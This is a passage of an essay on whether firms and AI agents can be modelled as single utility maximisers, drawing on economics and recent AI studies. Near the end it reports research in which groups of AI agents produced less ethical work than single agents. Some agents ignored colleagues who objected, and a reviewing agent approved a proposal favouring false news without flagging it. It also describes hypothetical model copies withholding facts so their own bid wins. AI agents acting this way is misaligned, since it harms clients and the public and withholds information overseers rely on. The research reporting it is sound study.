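The model also assumes that the firm can always carry on as before. When Petra and Joel's lease runs out, they have to move somewhere, and a rule of "no change without consent" no longer determines what the firm does if they disagree. Owners of joint ventures often prepare for such a deadlock by agreeing on a way to separate. Under one common clause, either owner may name a price per share, and the other must then buy or sell at that price. This ends the deadlock by leaving the firm with one owner, and any consistent ranking the firm has afterwards is that owner's.

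Unlike John and David, partners can pay each other instead of using a lottery. For example, Petra might value the central office at $60,000 a year more than the riverside one, while Joel values the riverside office at $40,000 a year more than the central one. A firm already by the river can then move to the centre if Petra pays Joel $50,000 a year. A firm already in the centre will stay there, because Joel can't offer Petra enough to leave. With such payments, the partnership ranks the two locations by their total value to both partners, and its starting location no longer affects where it ends up.

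But each partner knows only their own figure for certain. Petra has a reason to say that the centre is worth only $45,000 more to her, and Joel has a reason to say that he needs $55,000. If neither changes their figure, the firm stays by the river. Joel's veto protects him from a bad move, but it also lets him hold out for more money.

Partners also can't list every future decision in advance, and the best time to sign is when they know least about those decisions. They can instead agree on a procedure, for example that Petra chooses the premises and Joel chooses the staff. This removes many vetoes without a separate bargain over each. The firm may still have no fixed rate of exchange between good premises and good staff, as with the two plant managers who put different values on preventing an injury.

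Neither of Wentworth's essays tests the argument on actual firms. In the second, Wentworth and Lorell challenge economists who say that most real markets have no representative agent. They argue that if members could all gain from a contract that completes their preferences, a third party could arrange it and keep a share of the gain, so either the group already behaves like a single agent or there is money to be made. Lawyers and investment bankers do earn fees from such work. But Wentworth and Lorell leave out a third possibility, that the contract costs more than it is worth. If the refit is worth $50,000 to Petra and Joel together, and reaching a binding agreement would cost $60,000 in legal fees and lost working time, they do better to stay in the shabby office.

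## When a firm can still be modelled as one agent

Petra and Joel's partnership has no complete ranking of its possible offices, yet it signs leases, pays rent and could sue its landlord. Being an agent is therefore different from maximising one utility function. A firm could be an agent with incomplete or even circular preferences, as many people presumably are. Conversely, a utility function can fit the motion of a falling stone, which isn't an agent in any useful sense.

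### Can a group be an agent?

*Group Agency* (List and Pettit, 2011) argues that companies, churches and states can be real agents, distinct from their members. In the book's account, an agent needs a picture of how things are, goals, and the ability to act on both. Its judgements must be mostly consistent, but its preferences need not satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. A group that votes may reach inconsistent judgements even if every member reasons perfectly.

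Suppose an electric heater company finds a fault in one model. Its three directors agree that the company should recall the model if and only if the fault could start a fire and is present in heaters already sold.

| Director | Could the fault start a fire? | Is it in heaters already sold? | Should we recall? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second | Yes | No | No |
| Third | No | Yes | No |
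| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the board adopts the majority's answer to each question, it accepts both reasons for a recall but rejects the recall. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager had earlier described the same pattern in courts with several judges. It resembles the voting cycle over the three expansion plans, except that the board is combining judgements rather than preferences.

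The heater company can avoid the contradiction if its board votes only on the two premises and lets the conclusion follow. The company then recalls the heater and can give a regulator consistent reasons for doing so, but this overrides the two of its three directors who think a recall is wrong. Voting only on the recall would respect the majority but leave the board without an agreed reason for its decision. Premise-based voting also gives directors a reason to misreport their views. If the second director falsely votes "no" on the fire risk, the first premise fails and the recall doesn't happen.

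List and Pettit proved in 2002 that when questions are logically connected in this way, no voting procedure can at once accept every combination of consistent individual judgements, give all members an equal say, settle every question in the same way from members' answers to that question alone, and always produce complete and consistent judgements for the group. Premise-based voting avoids this result because it treats the recall differently from the other two questions. Polling the directors about the recall would therefore not reveal the company's position on it. List and Pettit see this as a large part of the case for treating such a group as an agent in its own right.

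The opposing view is that only individuals act. The German sociologist Max Weber held a version of it, as did Jensen and Meckling, who described the firm as a legal fiction. In the heater case, three people voted, a chair announced the result and some employees wrote to customers, which seems to leave nothing for the company to do. List and Pettit agree that people carry out every corporate act. The dilemma shows that "the company's judgement" can't be shorthand for what most directors think, but an individualist can accept this, since individuals agreed to follow the voting procedure.

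In a review of the book, Champagne (2014) complains that it makes an easy matter look very difficult, because teenagers and social scientists treat groups as agents all the time with great success. That success is a good reason to keep talking about groups as agents, although it doesn't settle what a company is.

*An Existing, Ecologically-Successful Genus of Collectively Intelligent Artificial Creatures* (Kuipers, 2012) treats corporations as agents under a definition from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's leading textbook on artificial intelligence. The textbook defines an agent as anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through actuators. Corporations also store knowledge, partly in databases and memos but mostly in their members' heads. They draw inferences too, for instance when colleagues check one person's proposal against the company's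 priorities before anyone acts on it.

Kuipers doesn't think corporations are persons and doubts that they are conscious. He says that their independence from their members varies with size. A tiny company is effectively the same agent as its founders, whereas Apple pushed out its founder Steve Jobs in 1985.

However, the textbook definition of an agent is easy to meet. Russell and Norvig say that one could view a pocket calculator as an agent, though this would hardly help anyone understand it. They offer the idea as a tool for analysing systems, not as a way to divide the world into agents and everything else. An individualist would add that other executives and directors, rather than Apple, removed Jobs. Kuipers accepts that the dispute was political, but says it was also how the corporation decided. Both descriptions fit the facts, so a modeller has to choose the one that better predicts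 what the firm will do.

### What the single-agent model gets right

Economists usually treat a firm as one profit maximiser, and this gives some reliable predictions. For example, a tax of t dollars per unit never leads such a firm to produce more. Let π(q) be the firm's profit before tax from producing q units, q₁ the output it chose before the tax was imposed, and q₂ the output it chooses afterwards.

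1. Before the tax, the firm could have produced q₂ and chose q₁, so π(q₁) ≥ π(q₂).
2. After the tax, it could still produce q₁ and chooses q₂, so π(q₂) − tq₂ ≥ π(q₁) − tq₁.
3. Adding the two lines and cancelling the profits leaves t(q₁ − q₂) ≥ 0, so q₂ is no larger than q₁.

We can make this argument without knowing anything about the firm's customers or technology. It also works for the chemical company that weighs injuries against profit, so a firm that responds in the predicted direction needn't care only about money, or maximise anything at all. Alchian pointed out in 1950 that a rise in costs can move a whole industry in the predicted direction simply because the firms it hurts most are less likely to survive.

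Retail chains are a harder test because a chain with shops in many states faces many different local taxes. Butters, Sacks and Seo (2022), in *How Do National Firms Respond to Local Cost Shocks?*, studied 35,151 shops in 96 American chains. If a chain sets each shop's price to suit local conditions, a local tax should affect prices only where it applies. If the chain charges the same price everywhere, the tax should raise prices slightly in every state. For example, a $1 tax in a state with a tenth of the chain's sales would raise its average cost by 10 cents.

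When taxes change, a chain with shops in many states adjusts its prices locally, much as a textbook maximiser would. In a 2021 draft of the paper, Butters and colleagues reported the results of 68 changes in taxes on beer, liquor, cigarettes and soft drinks. A $1 increase raised prices by $1.01 in the shops it applied to and had no measurable effect on prices in the same chains' shops elsewhere. When Washington State raised its beer tax in 2010, one chain that made 93% of its beer sales there passed on 94 cents of each dollar, and so did four national chains.

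### One price in every town

The same model does badly at explaining why a chain's prices differ so little between towns. A shop without close rivals earns the most by charging

c × ε / (ε − 1),

where c is the cost of one more unit and ε is the percentage by which sales fall when the price rises by 1%. If an item costs the chain $2, it should charge $3.00 in a town where ε is 3, and $2.50 in a town where shoppers are more sensitive to price and ε is 5. If each shop sells 1,000 units at its own best price, the chain earns $1,500. The best single price for both towns is about $2.75, which earns $1,439, or 4% less.

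DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2019), in *Uniform Pricing in U.S. Retail Chains*, found that most American food, drugstore and mass-merchandise chains charge nearly the same prices in all their shops, even though customers and competition vary widely. They estimated that the median chain would make $16 million more profit a year if it charged the most profitable price in each shop. According to Butters and colleagues' summary of the evidence, two shops' weekly prices are within 1% of each other 62% of the time if they belong to the same chain, but only 10% of the time if they belong to different chains.

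Differences in average prices between chains fit the single-maximiser model much better. DellaVigna and Gentzkow found them broadly consistent with profit maximisation. The model can therefore help explain why one chain is more expensive than another, but the price of cereal in a chain's other shops is a better predictor of its price in one particular shop.

The $16 million isn't evidence that a chain lacks a utility function. A chain that charges the same price everywhere is at least consistent, like the conglomerate that used one discount rate for every project. It may also be avoiding costs the estimate leaves out, such as the work of setting thousands of local prices or the anger of customers who find another branch cheaper. DellaVigna and Gentzkow emphasize managers' inertia and concern for the brand.

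It is harder to explain why chains respond to local costs but not to local demand. Butters and colleagues cite research in which a shop's revenue fell by 16% when a Walmart opened nearby, but its prices didn't change. Losing customers wouldn't by itself change the best price in the formula above, but a new rival should make the remaining customers more sensitive to price. One explanation that Butters and colleagues consider is that managers notice changes in cost more easily than changes in demand. A new tax appears on an invoice, but head office gets no such notice when shoppers in one town become more sensitive to price. If so, the people who set prices may share the chain's goal but lack the information to pursue it in every town.

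### A plant closure in three models

A plant closure shows how much the choice of model can matter. This example adapts a partnership model from Radner (1989), *Dynamic Games in Organization Theory*. If a plant's owners provide x units of upkeep and its workers provide y units of care, it produces 40(x + y), with all amounts in thousands of dollars a year. Upkeep costs the owners x², and care takes effort that the workers value at y². The company could instead close the plant and rent out the site for 700.

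If the company is one maximiser that counts everyone's costs, it chooses x and y to maximise 40(x + y) − x² − y². It therefore chooses 20 units of each, which gives 1,600 − 800 = 800. This is more than the rent, so the plant stays open.

The company can instead be modelled as a bargaining coalition, in the spirit of Cyert and March, whose members split the plant's output equally. The owners bear the full cost of upkeep but receive only half of what it produces, so they maximise 20(x + y) − x² and stop at 10 units. The workers face the same trade-off over care and also stop at 10 units. The plant is then worth 800 − 200 = 600, or 300 to each side. If they closed it and shared the rent, each side would get 350, so the coalition has reason to close a plant that a single maximiser would keep.

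The coalition can do better if the two sides expect to keep dealing with each other. When both supply 20 units, each gets 400 a year. A side that cuts back to 10 gets 500 for one year, but if the other side then cuts back too, both get 300 a year from then on. Each side does at least as well by cooperating if it values a dollar next year at 50 cents or more today.

A credible rumour that the plant will close next year removes this threat. Both sides immediately cut back, and closing becomes the better choice even if the rumour was false when it began. The single-maximiser model can't produce this result because it has no separate parties who could lose trust in each other. Patience is also less reliable in practice than in this example. Radner shows that when partners can't observe each other's effort and luck affects the output, the losses may persist however patient they are.

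In a third model, the team, members share a goal but may have different information. The economist Jacob Marschak introduced this model, and his *Elements for a Theory of Teams* (1955) described the team as "a particularly simple form of organization". Radner (2018) defines a team as several decision-makers who have common interests and beliefs but control different decisions and may have different information. *Economic Analysis of Teams* (2006) notes that economists often use the word more loosely, but Marschak and Radner's 1972 book reserved it for organisations whose members have only common interests.

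If the plant's owners, managers and workers form a team, they all supply 20 units and the plant earns 800. This year the plant also needs an overhaul that costs 50, without which it would earn only 500. Today the plant manager has to decide on the overhaul, and head office has to decide whether to rent out the site. Only head office knows the rent on offer, which is 700 with a probability of 90% and 900 with a probability of 10%. The table shows what the company earns on average under different rules.

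| Plant manager | Head office | Average earnings |
|---|---|---|
| Never overhauls | Always rents out the site | 720 |
| Always overhauls | Never rents out the site | 750 |
| Always overhauls | Rents out the site for 900 | 760 |
| Overhauls unless told of an offer of 900 | Rents out the site for 900 and tells the manager beforehand | 765 |

Telling the plant manager about the offer is worth only $5,000 on average. If the reporting costs more than that, the team does best without it. The company then has a one-in-ten chance of paying for an overhaul on the day it closes the plant.

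Head office and the plant manager want exactly the same thing here, and each follows the best rule available, although an outsider might conclude that their goals differ. A person with all of their combined information would not have ordered the overhaul, so the company's actions don't look like those of one well-informed maximiser. But its choice of rules does maximise expected earnings once we count the cost of communication. A utility function can therefore explain how a firm organises its decisions even when those decisions seem to conflict.

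One way to tell a team from a coalition is to give people the information they lack. This would stop the wasted overhauls in the team, but it wouldn't help the coalition, where both sides already know all the relevant figures and still put in too little. They need a contract or a reason to trust each other. Many firms have both problems. Groves (1973), in *Incentives in Teams*, applied the methods of team theory to organisations whose leaders can't monitor employees with aims of their own. For example, if the plant manager would lose their job in a closure, they might order the overhaul even after hearing about the higher rent, hoping to change head office's mind.

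### Before choosing a model

The right model depends partly on what it is meant to predict. A finance ministry that wants to know whether a beer tax will raise prices can treat each chain as one maximiser. A union that wants to know whether accepting lower pay would save a plant needs the coalition model, because the answer depends on what the owners would do next. An auditor who finds that a firm overhauled a plant and closed it on the same day should find out who knew what that morning before accusing anyone of working against the company.

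A single-agent model is also more reliable if the same people will make the next decision under the same rule. A model that has worked may fail after shares are sold, a new chief executive takes over or the voting rules change.

A modeller also shouldn't assume that all firms have the same objective. Donaldson (2019) argues in *Androids and Corporations* that a firm making ball bearings for other businesses may adopt profit as its only purpose, while a hospital or a pharmaceutical firm must also value health. He is writing about what firms ought to pursue, but a model that assumes a hospital pursues only profit will probably predict its decisions badly.

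Finally, the modeller should test the model on decisions that weren't used to build it. If the chemical company's past choices imply that it would pay roughly the same amount to prevent an injury at either plant, a single utility function should predict its next safety decision reasonably well. If the amounts are very different, the modeller should treat the plants as two agents, even if both managers report to the same chief executive.

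## Whether AI agents differ in kind from firms

The forum reader thought that a company has many utility functions and an AI has one. The chemical company whose two plant managers value injuries differently fits the first part of that view. We can test AI systems the same way, by checking whether one utility function predicts their decisions.

Arbital's page on corporations and superintelligences supports half of the reader's contrast. It says that corporations don't meet the conditions under which coherence theorems imply expected-utility maximisation, but that neither do the humans inside them. Employees don't always work towards the same goals. An executive may turn down a profitable deal for fear of personal legal liability. Outsiders can often see a strategy that would serve a company's apparent goals better than its current one.

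The Arbital page contrasts companies with a paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. With more computers, the AI could run more copies of itself, which would cooperate perfectly, whereas a growing company has to hire people with lives of their own. In the page's example, if a company had a rival's chief executive murdered, some of the benefit would go to people who hadn't taken the legal risk.

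But this compares real companies with a machine that has one utility function by definition. It shows how a single-minded AI would differ from a firm, not whether any AI will be single-minded. Several of the page's other contrasts, such as speed of thought, are about ability, which is separate from having a single objective. In another of the page's examples, a team drawn from the whole world played the chess champion Garry Kasparov with one clear objective, to beat him, and lost.

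AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* takes a common argument that advanced AI will be disastrous and applies it to corporations. ("X-risk" means existential risk, such as human extinction.) On this version, firms pursue goals because doing so is profitable, their goals differ from humanity's, and they are more capable than any individual, so they should end up controlling the future. We don't usually think that they will. One possible reply is that companies aren't coherent enough to be so dangerous. AI Impacts responds that proponents of the original argument must then explain why AI systems will be coherent. Firms and AIs may still differ, but anyone who relies on a difference between them needs evidence for it.

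Companies and current AI systems also make decisions in similar ways. A bank may rule out every deal that might be illegal and then choose the most profitable of the rest. Developers train AI systems to refuse harmful requests and otherwise to be as useful as possible. If the bank's rule is absolute, its preferences violate Continuity, because it will give up a fixed profit to avoid any chance of breaking the law, however small. The preferences of an AI with an absolute rule would violate Continuity for the same reason.

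### Would an AI have to become consistent?

Even if today's AI systems are inconsistent, future ones might not be, because inconsistency can be expensive. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, examines an argument of this kind about artificial general intelligence, which he takes to mean AI with at least the cognitive abilities of humans:

1. Anyone who violates one of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms is open to a money pump.
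2. Advanced AI will be too competent for anyone to pump it.
3. It will therefore satisfy the axioms and act as if it maximises expected utility.

Bales rejects the first step because nobody has found a money pump for Continuity. The closest case is an agent that will pay a penny to avoid a 10% risk of some bad outcome, and still pay a penny when the risk is 1%, 0.1% or smaller. The agent isn't taking a sure loss, because it gets a lower risk for its penny, even if that looks like a poor bargain. The bank is in the same position when it pays to remove a tiny legal risk. Completeness is more controversial. Bales suspects that the money pump for it works when the aim is to predict how an AI will behave, while Thornley denies that such arguments succeed.

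He objects to the second step partly by pointing to firms. Companies face harsh competition, yet many of their boards decide by majority vote, which can produce circular preferences. Presumably the danger is small or voting has advantages that outweigh it, and the same could be true of an AI. To pump an AI, someone would have to know its preferences and control something it wanted, as the property company controlled the three factory sites. Satisfying the axioms also wouldn't protect an AI from lies, threats or traders who know more than it does. Its developers might protect it better by teaching it more about finance.

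Consistency also takes computation. An AI that describes the world with 30 yes-or-no facts has about a billion possible situations to consider. At a million situations a second, it could work out one option's expected utility in 18 minutes. With 60 facts, it would need more than 36,000 years. A cruder description or an approximate method makes the problem manageable, but the AI then loses detail or only approximately maximises expected utility. Companies have the same problem with their forecasts.

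Bales adds an odder problem, which arises when an AI helps to build its successor. Suppose the original AI prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. A successor with consistent preferences has to lack one of these preferences and might prefer A to C instead. It will then pay to exchange C for A, which the original AI considers a waste of money. The board with the three factory sites would have the same problem if it handed the decision to its finance director, who would pay to move from C to A although both other directors prefer C.

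Bales concludes that exploitation may push an AI towards behaving like an expected-utility maximiser, mainly in situations it meets often or where somebody might really exploit it. Wentworth and Lorell's contracts would push a group whose members have vetoes in the same direction. Both pressures also act on firms, so they could produce a difference in kind only if they made AI systems fully consistent and always failed to do the same for firms. They may well make AI systems more consistent than firms, since retraining a program could be easier than getting partners to renegotiate.

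### What language models say they prefer

Many current AI agents run on large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text and produce text in reply. Researchers can ask such a model to choose between many pairs of outcomes, then check whether one utility function fits its answers. *Utility Engineering* (2025) did this across diverse scenarios and found that more capable models had more coherent preferences. *Institutional AI* (2026) summarises similar findings that the preferences of larger models are more transitive, fit a utility function better and have more of the properties that expected-utility theory requires. Developers did not intend some of these preferences, such as valuing people in some countries above people in others.

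A language model may answer the same question differently on different occasions, so no utility function can reproduce its answers exactly. Researchers therefore use a random utility model, which gives each outcome a fixed score, adds a random amount to each score at every comparison, and picks the outcome with the higher total. Suppose A scores one point more than B, and the gap between their random amounts follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of one point. A will then have the higher total 84% of the time.

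This makes a prediction that researchers can test. If a language model chooses A over B 80% of the time and B over C 70% of the time, it should choose A over C at least 80% of the time. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) measured how far models' choices fell short of this requirement and compared the shortfall with what chance would produce if a random utility model were correct. The choices fell further short than chance or biases from the prompt, such as the order of the options, could explain. The paper found that several underlying rankings predict the choices better than one.

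The three directors who disagreed about plans A, B and C show how several rankings can produce such a pattern. If a randomly chosen director answered each question, the board would choose A over B two times in three and B over C two times in three, but A over C only one time in three. No single set of scores fits these figures. A language model could show the same pattern without containing anything like three directors.

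These findings are compatible with those of *Utility Engineering*. A single utility function could fit larger models better than smaller ones and still miss a regular pattern in the larger models' choices. For some purposes the fit may be good enough, as it is when economists treat a retail chain as a single maximiser to predict the effect of a beer tax.

Language models also make judgements about what other people want. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, tested six models on flights, apartments and hotels, using numerical judgements such as how much a person would be willing to pay. Consistency means, for example, that if flight A is worth $60 more to someone than flight B, and B is worth $40 more than flight C, then A should be worth $100 more than C. They found large and persistent inconsistencies, and concluded that no single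 utility function can faithfully summarise the judgements. Because the models were guessing a customer's preferences, this is weak evidence about their own. It is more relevant to agents that act for customers, since some developers fit a utility function to such judgements and let an agent act on it. The agent may then behave consistently, but only because the fitting smoothed over contradictions in the judgements.

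Consistent answers may also have little to do with behaviour. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, reproduced the finding that language models state consistent preferences. They then promised models an outcome in return for high-quality work on various tasks. No model did better work on any task when promised an outcome it had ranked highly than when promised one it had ranked low, or nothing.

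The models may already have been doing their best, or they may have treated the promise as fiction. Even so, the experiment is a reason for caution about inferring a utility function from answers to a questionnaire. The same caution applies to inferring a company's utility function from the goals it announces in its annual reports.

### Intelligence, coherence and errors

In 2023 the AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein tried to compare machines and organisations on the same scale. Volunteers with a background in neuroscience or machine learning listed 60 entities, including AI models, animals, well-known people, and institutions such as companies and governments. Five people then ranked all 60 by intelligence, and six ranked them by coherence. The instructions described coherence partly as how well an entity's behaviour could be explained as trying to maximise a single fixed utility function.

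Within each category, including organisations, raters tended to rank the more intelligent entities as less coherent. They also judged AI models far less coherent than living creatures of similar intelligence. This is roughly the opposite of what the forum reader would expect. However, the survey covered only the opinions of a few people who knew Sohl-Dickstein, and the models they ranked are now several years old. The raters also disagreed widely about coherence, and Sohl-Dickstein acknowledged that they may have ranked clever entities as incoherent because the plans of such entities are harder to understand.

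Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, a group that included Sohl-Dickstein, replaced opinions with measurements. They gave language models tasks with known correct results and generally collected at least 30 attempts at each. They then divided the models' errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

For a task with a numerical answer, bias is the gap between the average answer and the correct one, and variance is the average squared distance of the answers from their own average. The researchers call variance's share of the total error "error-incoherence". The table applies these definitions to three imaginary purchasing agents told to order 100 parts.

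| Agent | Orders | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | Always 110 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0% |
| Erratic | 90 or 110, equally often | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100% |
| Precise | 99 or 101, equally often | 0 | 1 | 1 | 100% |

The study covered leading models from the summer of 2025, including Anthropic's Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, as well as the Qwen3 family. The tasks included science questions, programming problems and questions about safety. Variance accounted for a larger share of the models' errors when they reasoned longer or took more actions. This was partly because harder questions take longer, but it also held when the researchers compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question.

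Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors than smaller ones on easy questions, but on the hardest questions their errors tended to be less consistent, though that trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As these models grew, their bias fell faster than their variance, meaning that their aim at the right point improved faster than their reliability in reaching it.

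Averaging several attempts reduces variance but not bias. If an agent's bias² is 20 and its variance is 80, its error-incoherence is 80%. Averaging four independent answers cuts the variance to 20 and the error-incoherence to 50%. A company can do much the same by averaging four forecasts of next year's sales, but neither a company nor an AI can average four attempts at an action such as closing a plant.

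The online critique *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* objects that this measure has little to do with having goals. The precise agent in the table scores 100% although it is plainly trying to order 100 parts. A broken program that gave the same answer to every question would score 0%. The critique adds that larger models were at least as coherent as smaller ones in most of the experiments, and argues that the small models in the imitation experiment missed their target because they lacked ability, not because they were aiming at something else. A reply on behalf of the researchers conceded that the word "coherence" had confused readers and that the study covered only the consistency of errors between attempts.

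The objection is right about utility functions. A firm that aims for 8% growth and gets anything between 2% and 14% still has a goal, even though it can't hit it reliably. Hägele and colleagues also acknowledge that their method needs a known target, which limits what it can reveal about open-ended or hidden goals. Their results are more useful for predicting how an AI agent will behave during a long task. If small deviations build up uncorrected, the agent's actions may stop looking like the pursuit of one goal, even if it started with one.

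A comment on *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* describes a kind of coherence that is more relevant to firms: how well something's parts work together, compared with how well they could. If someone could profit by trading between the parts, as the forklift dealer did, that is a sign of incoherence. The commenter thinks that Google is less coherent in this sense than when it had fewer than ten employees, although it is far more capable. An AI system could also become more capable and less coherent, especially if it consisted of many agents.

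### Firms staffed by AI agents

Sohl-Dickstein suggested in 2023 that internal rules might let organisations pursue a goal more coherently than individuals can. If so, he thought, developers might do well to build frameworks in which many AI models work together. He and colleagues tested such frameworks in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu et al., 2026), comparing a single AI agent with a group of agents that had different roles, exchanged messages and worked towards a common goal. The same language model ran the single agent and every member of the group.

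The researchers used 12 tasks in which business goals conflicted with ethical ones. In ten of them, an AI consultancy with managers, specialists and interns wrote a proposal for a client. These ten were based on cases in which American federal agencies had acted against companies. One client was a regional bank that wanted to grow, and the real case involved discriminatory lending. In the other two tasks, an AI software team wrote programs. One program had to recommend news articles from a collection in which false stories tended to attract more views. The other had to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, when treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging them.

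Another AI model graded the consultancy's proposals for business value and adherence to the published principles Anthropic uses to train its Claude models. The software's ethics score depended on the share of false articles recommended or sepsis cases missed. With Anthropic's Opus 4.1 model, the organisations did better than single agents on business goals and worse on ethics.

Part of the gap arose because single agents refused more often to write a proposal, and a refusal earned a perfect ethics score. On a scale from 1 to 7, single agents scored 2.92 points higher on ethics overall and 2.27 points higher without refusals. Human raters who judged 74 of the proposals also favoured single agents, with average ratings, converted to a scale from 0 to 1, of 0.72 for single agents and 0.38 for organisations.

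The researchers repeated the experiment with a newer model, Opus 4.5. The table shows the organisations' scores minus single agents' scores, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Task | Business, Opus 4.1 | Business, Opus 4.5 | Ethics, Opus 4.1 | Ethics, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | +0.550 | +0.062 | −0.483 | −0.045 |
| News articles | +0.087 | +0.098 | −0.142 | −0.142 |
| Sepsis | +0.163 | +0.013 | −0.154 | −0.007 |

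The gap nearly disappeared in two settings and stayed the same in the third. Two OpenAI models showed no general gap. GPT-4.1 had low ethics scores whether it worked alone or in a group, and organisations of GPT-5-mini agents were less effective than single agents, partly because the model had trouble with instructions such as how to format emails. A group of AI agents can therefore pursue different ends from a single agent running on the same model, but it doesn't always.

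The transcripts point to causes that would be familiar in a human firm. A manager agent divided the work, and agents with narrow jobs such as financial projections left out ethical concerns outside their instructions. Some agents with broader roles objected, but their colleagues ignored their emails and then stopped writing to them. Simple forms of review didn't close the gap. In one run of the news task, an agent proposed an evaluation method that favoured false stories as much as possible. The reviewing agent had written a more balanced program itself, yet it approved the proposal without mentioning the conflict.

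The organisations could still have had a utility function. An organisation that always gave up the same amount of ethics for the same business gain would have one, though it would differ from the single agent's. But the transcripts make a fixed trade-off seem unlikely, because the outcome could depend on which agent got which job and whom the others kept on their mailing list. Similarly, the washing-machine company was inconsistent because its choice of inspection method depended on which manager had last missed a target.

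### Do copies share an objective?

Arbital's paperclip maximiser can rely on its copies because its goal doesn't depend on who makes the paperclips. Copies of an agent whose goal does depend on who achieves it could compete. Suppose a company asks two copies of one model to each draft a bid for a contract, and will submit the better one. The first copy's bid would earn the company $5.5 million and the second's $5 million. The first copy also knows a fact that would raise the value of the second's bid to $6 million.

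If both copies want the company to earn as much as possible, the first will share the fact. If each instead wants its own bid to win, the first will keep quiet and the company will lose $500,000. The copies are still exactly alike in the second case, since both follow the rule "my bid should win". Two employees who want the same promotion are alike in the same way. Copies therefore form a team in Marschak's sense only if their common goal concerns the result and not each copy's own part in it.

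Prompts and roles can divide copies further. If a company gives one copy a cost target and another a quality target, it puts them in the same position as the washing-machine company's two managers. Shen and colleagues assembled 90 AI consultancies and varied the share of agents instructed to ignore ethics. Reducing that share raised the ethics score and lowered the business score. In the organisations with the best combinations of scores, the agents often all had the same kind of prompt. We would expect this if organisations with mixed prompts wasted effort on conflicting trade-offs, as the chemical company did.

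Even copies with identical prompts may act differently, because a language model's output is usually partly random. In one example from Hägele and colleagues, Sonnet 4 answered a question about its own disconnection differently almost every time. If ten copies varied this much when deciding the same question for different branches of a company, the company might end up with several policies.

Copies of a language model lack some of the motives that divide human employees. If 23 copies ran the divisions of Thaler's media company, none would have a mortgage or a career to protect, so they might accept all 23 investments. But if their main instruction was to avoid a loss in their own division, they might refuse as firmly as the executives did. A single copy would not necessarily have a simple objective either. Critch's machine serves two owners and has to shift weight between them as evidence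 comes in, so their disagreement still affects its decisions.

AI agents would differ in kind from firms only if they had some feature that no firm could have. A single utility function isn't such a feature, because a firm can have one if its sole owner has consistent preferences and makes every decision. The evidence so far also suggests that a single utility function describes language models only approximately. Somebody might one day build a machine that explicitly calculates and maximises one function. It would be more coherent than any large company, but its coherence would come from that design rather than from being an AI.

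The remaining difference is one of degree, in how easily an owner can get the parts to apply the same values. If the chemical company wants its two plant managers to put the same value on preventing an injury, it has to persuade them, pay them or replace them. If copies of a language model run the plants, the company can put the $4 million figure in both prompts in a few seconds, though it would still have to check that both copies used it.
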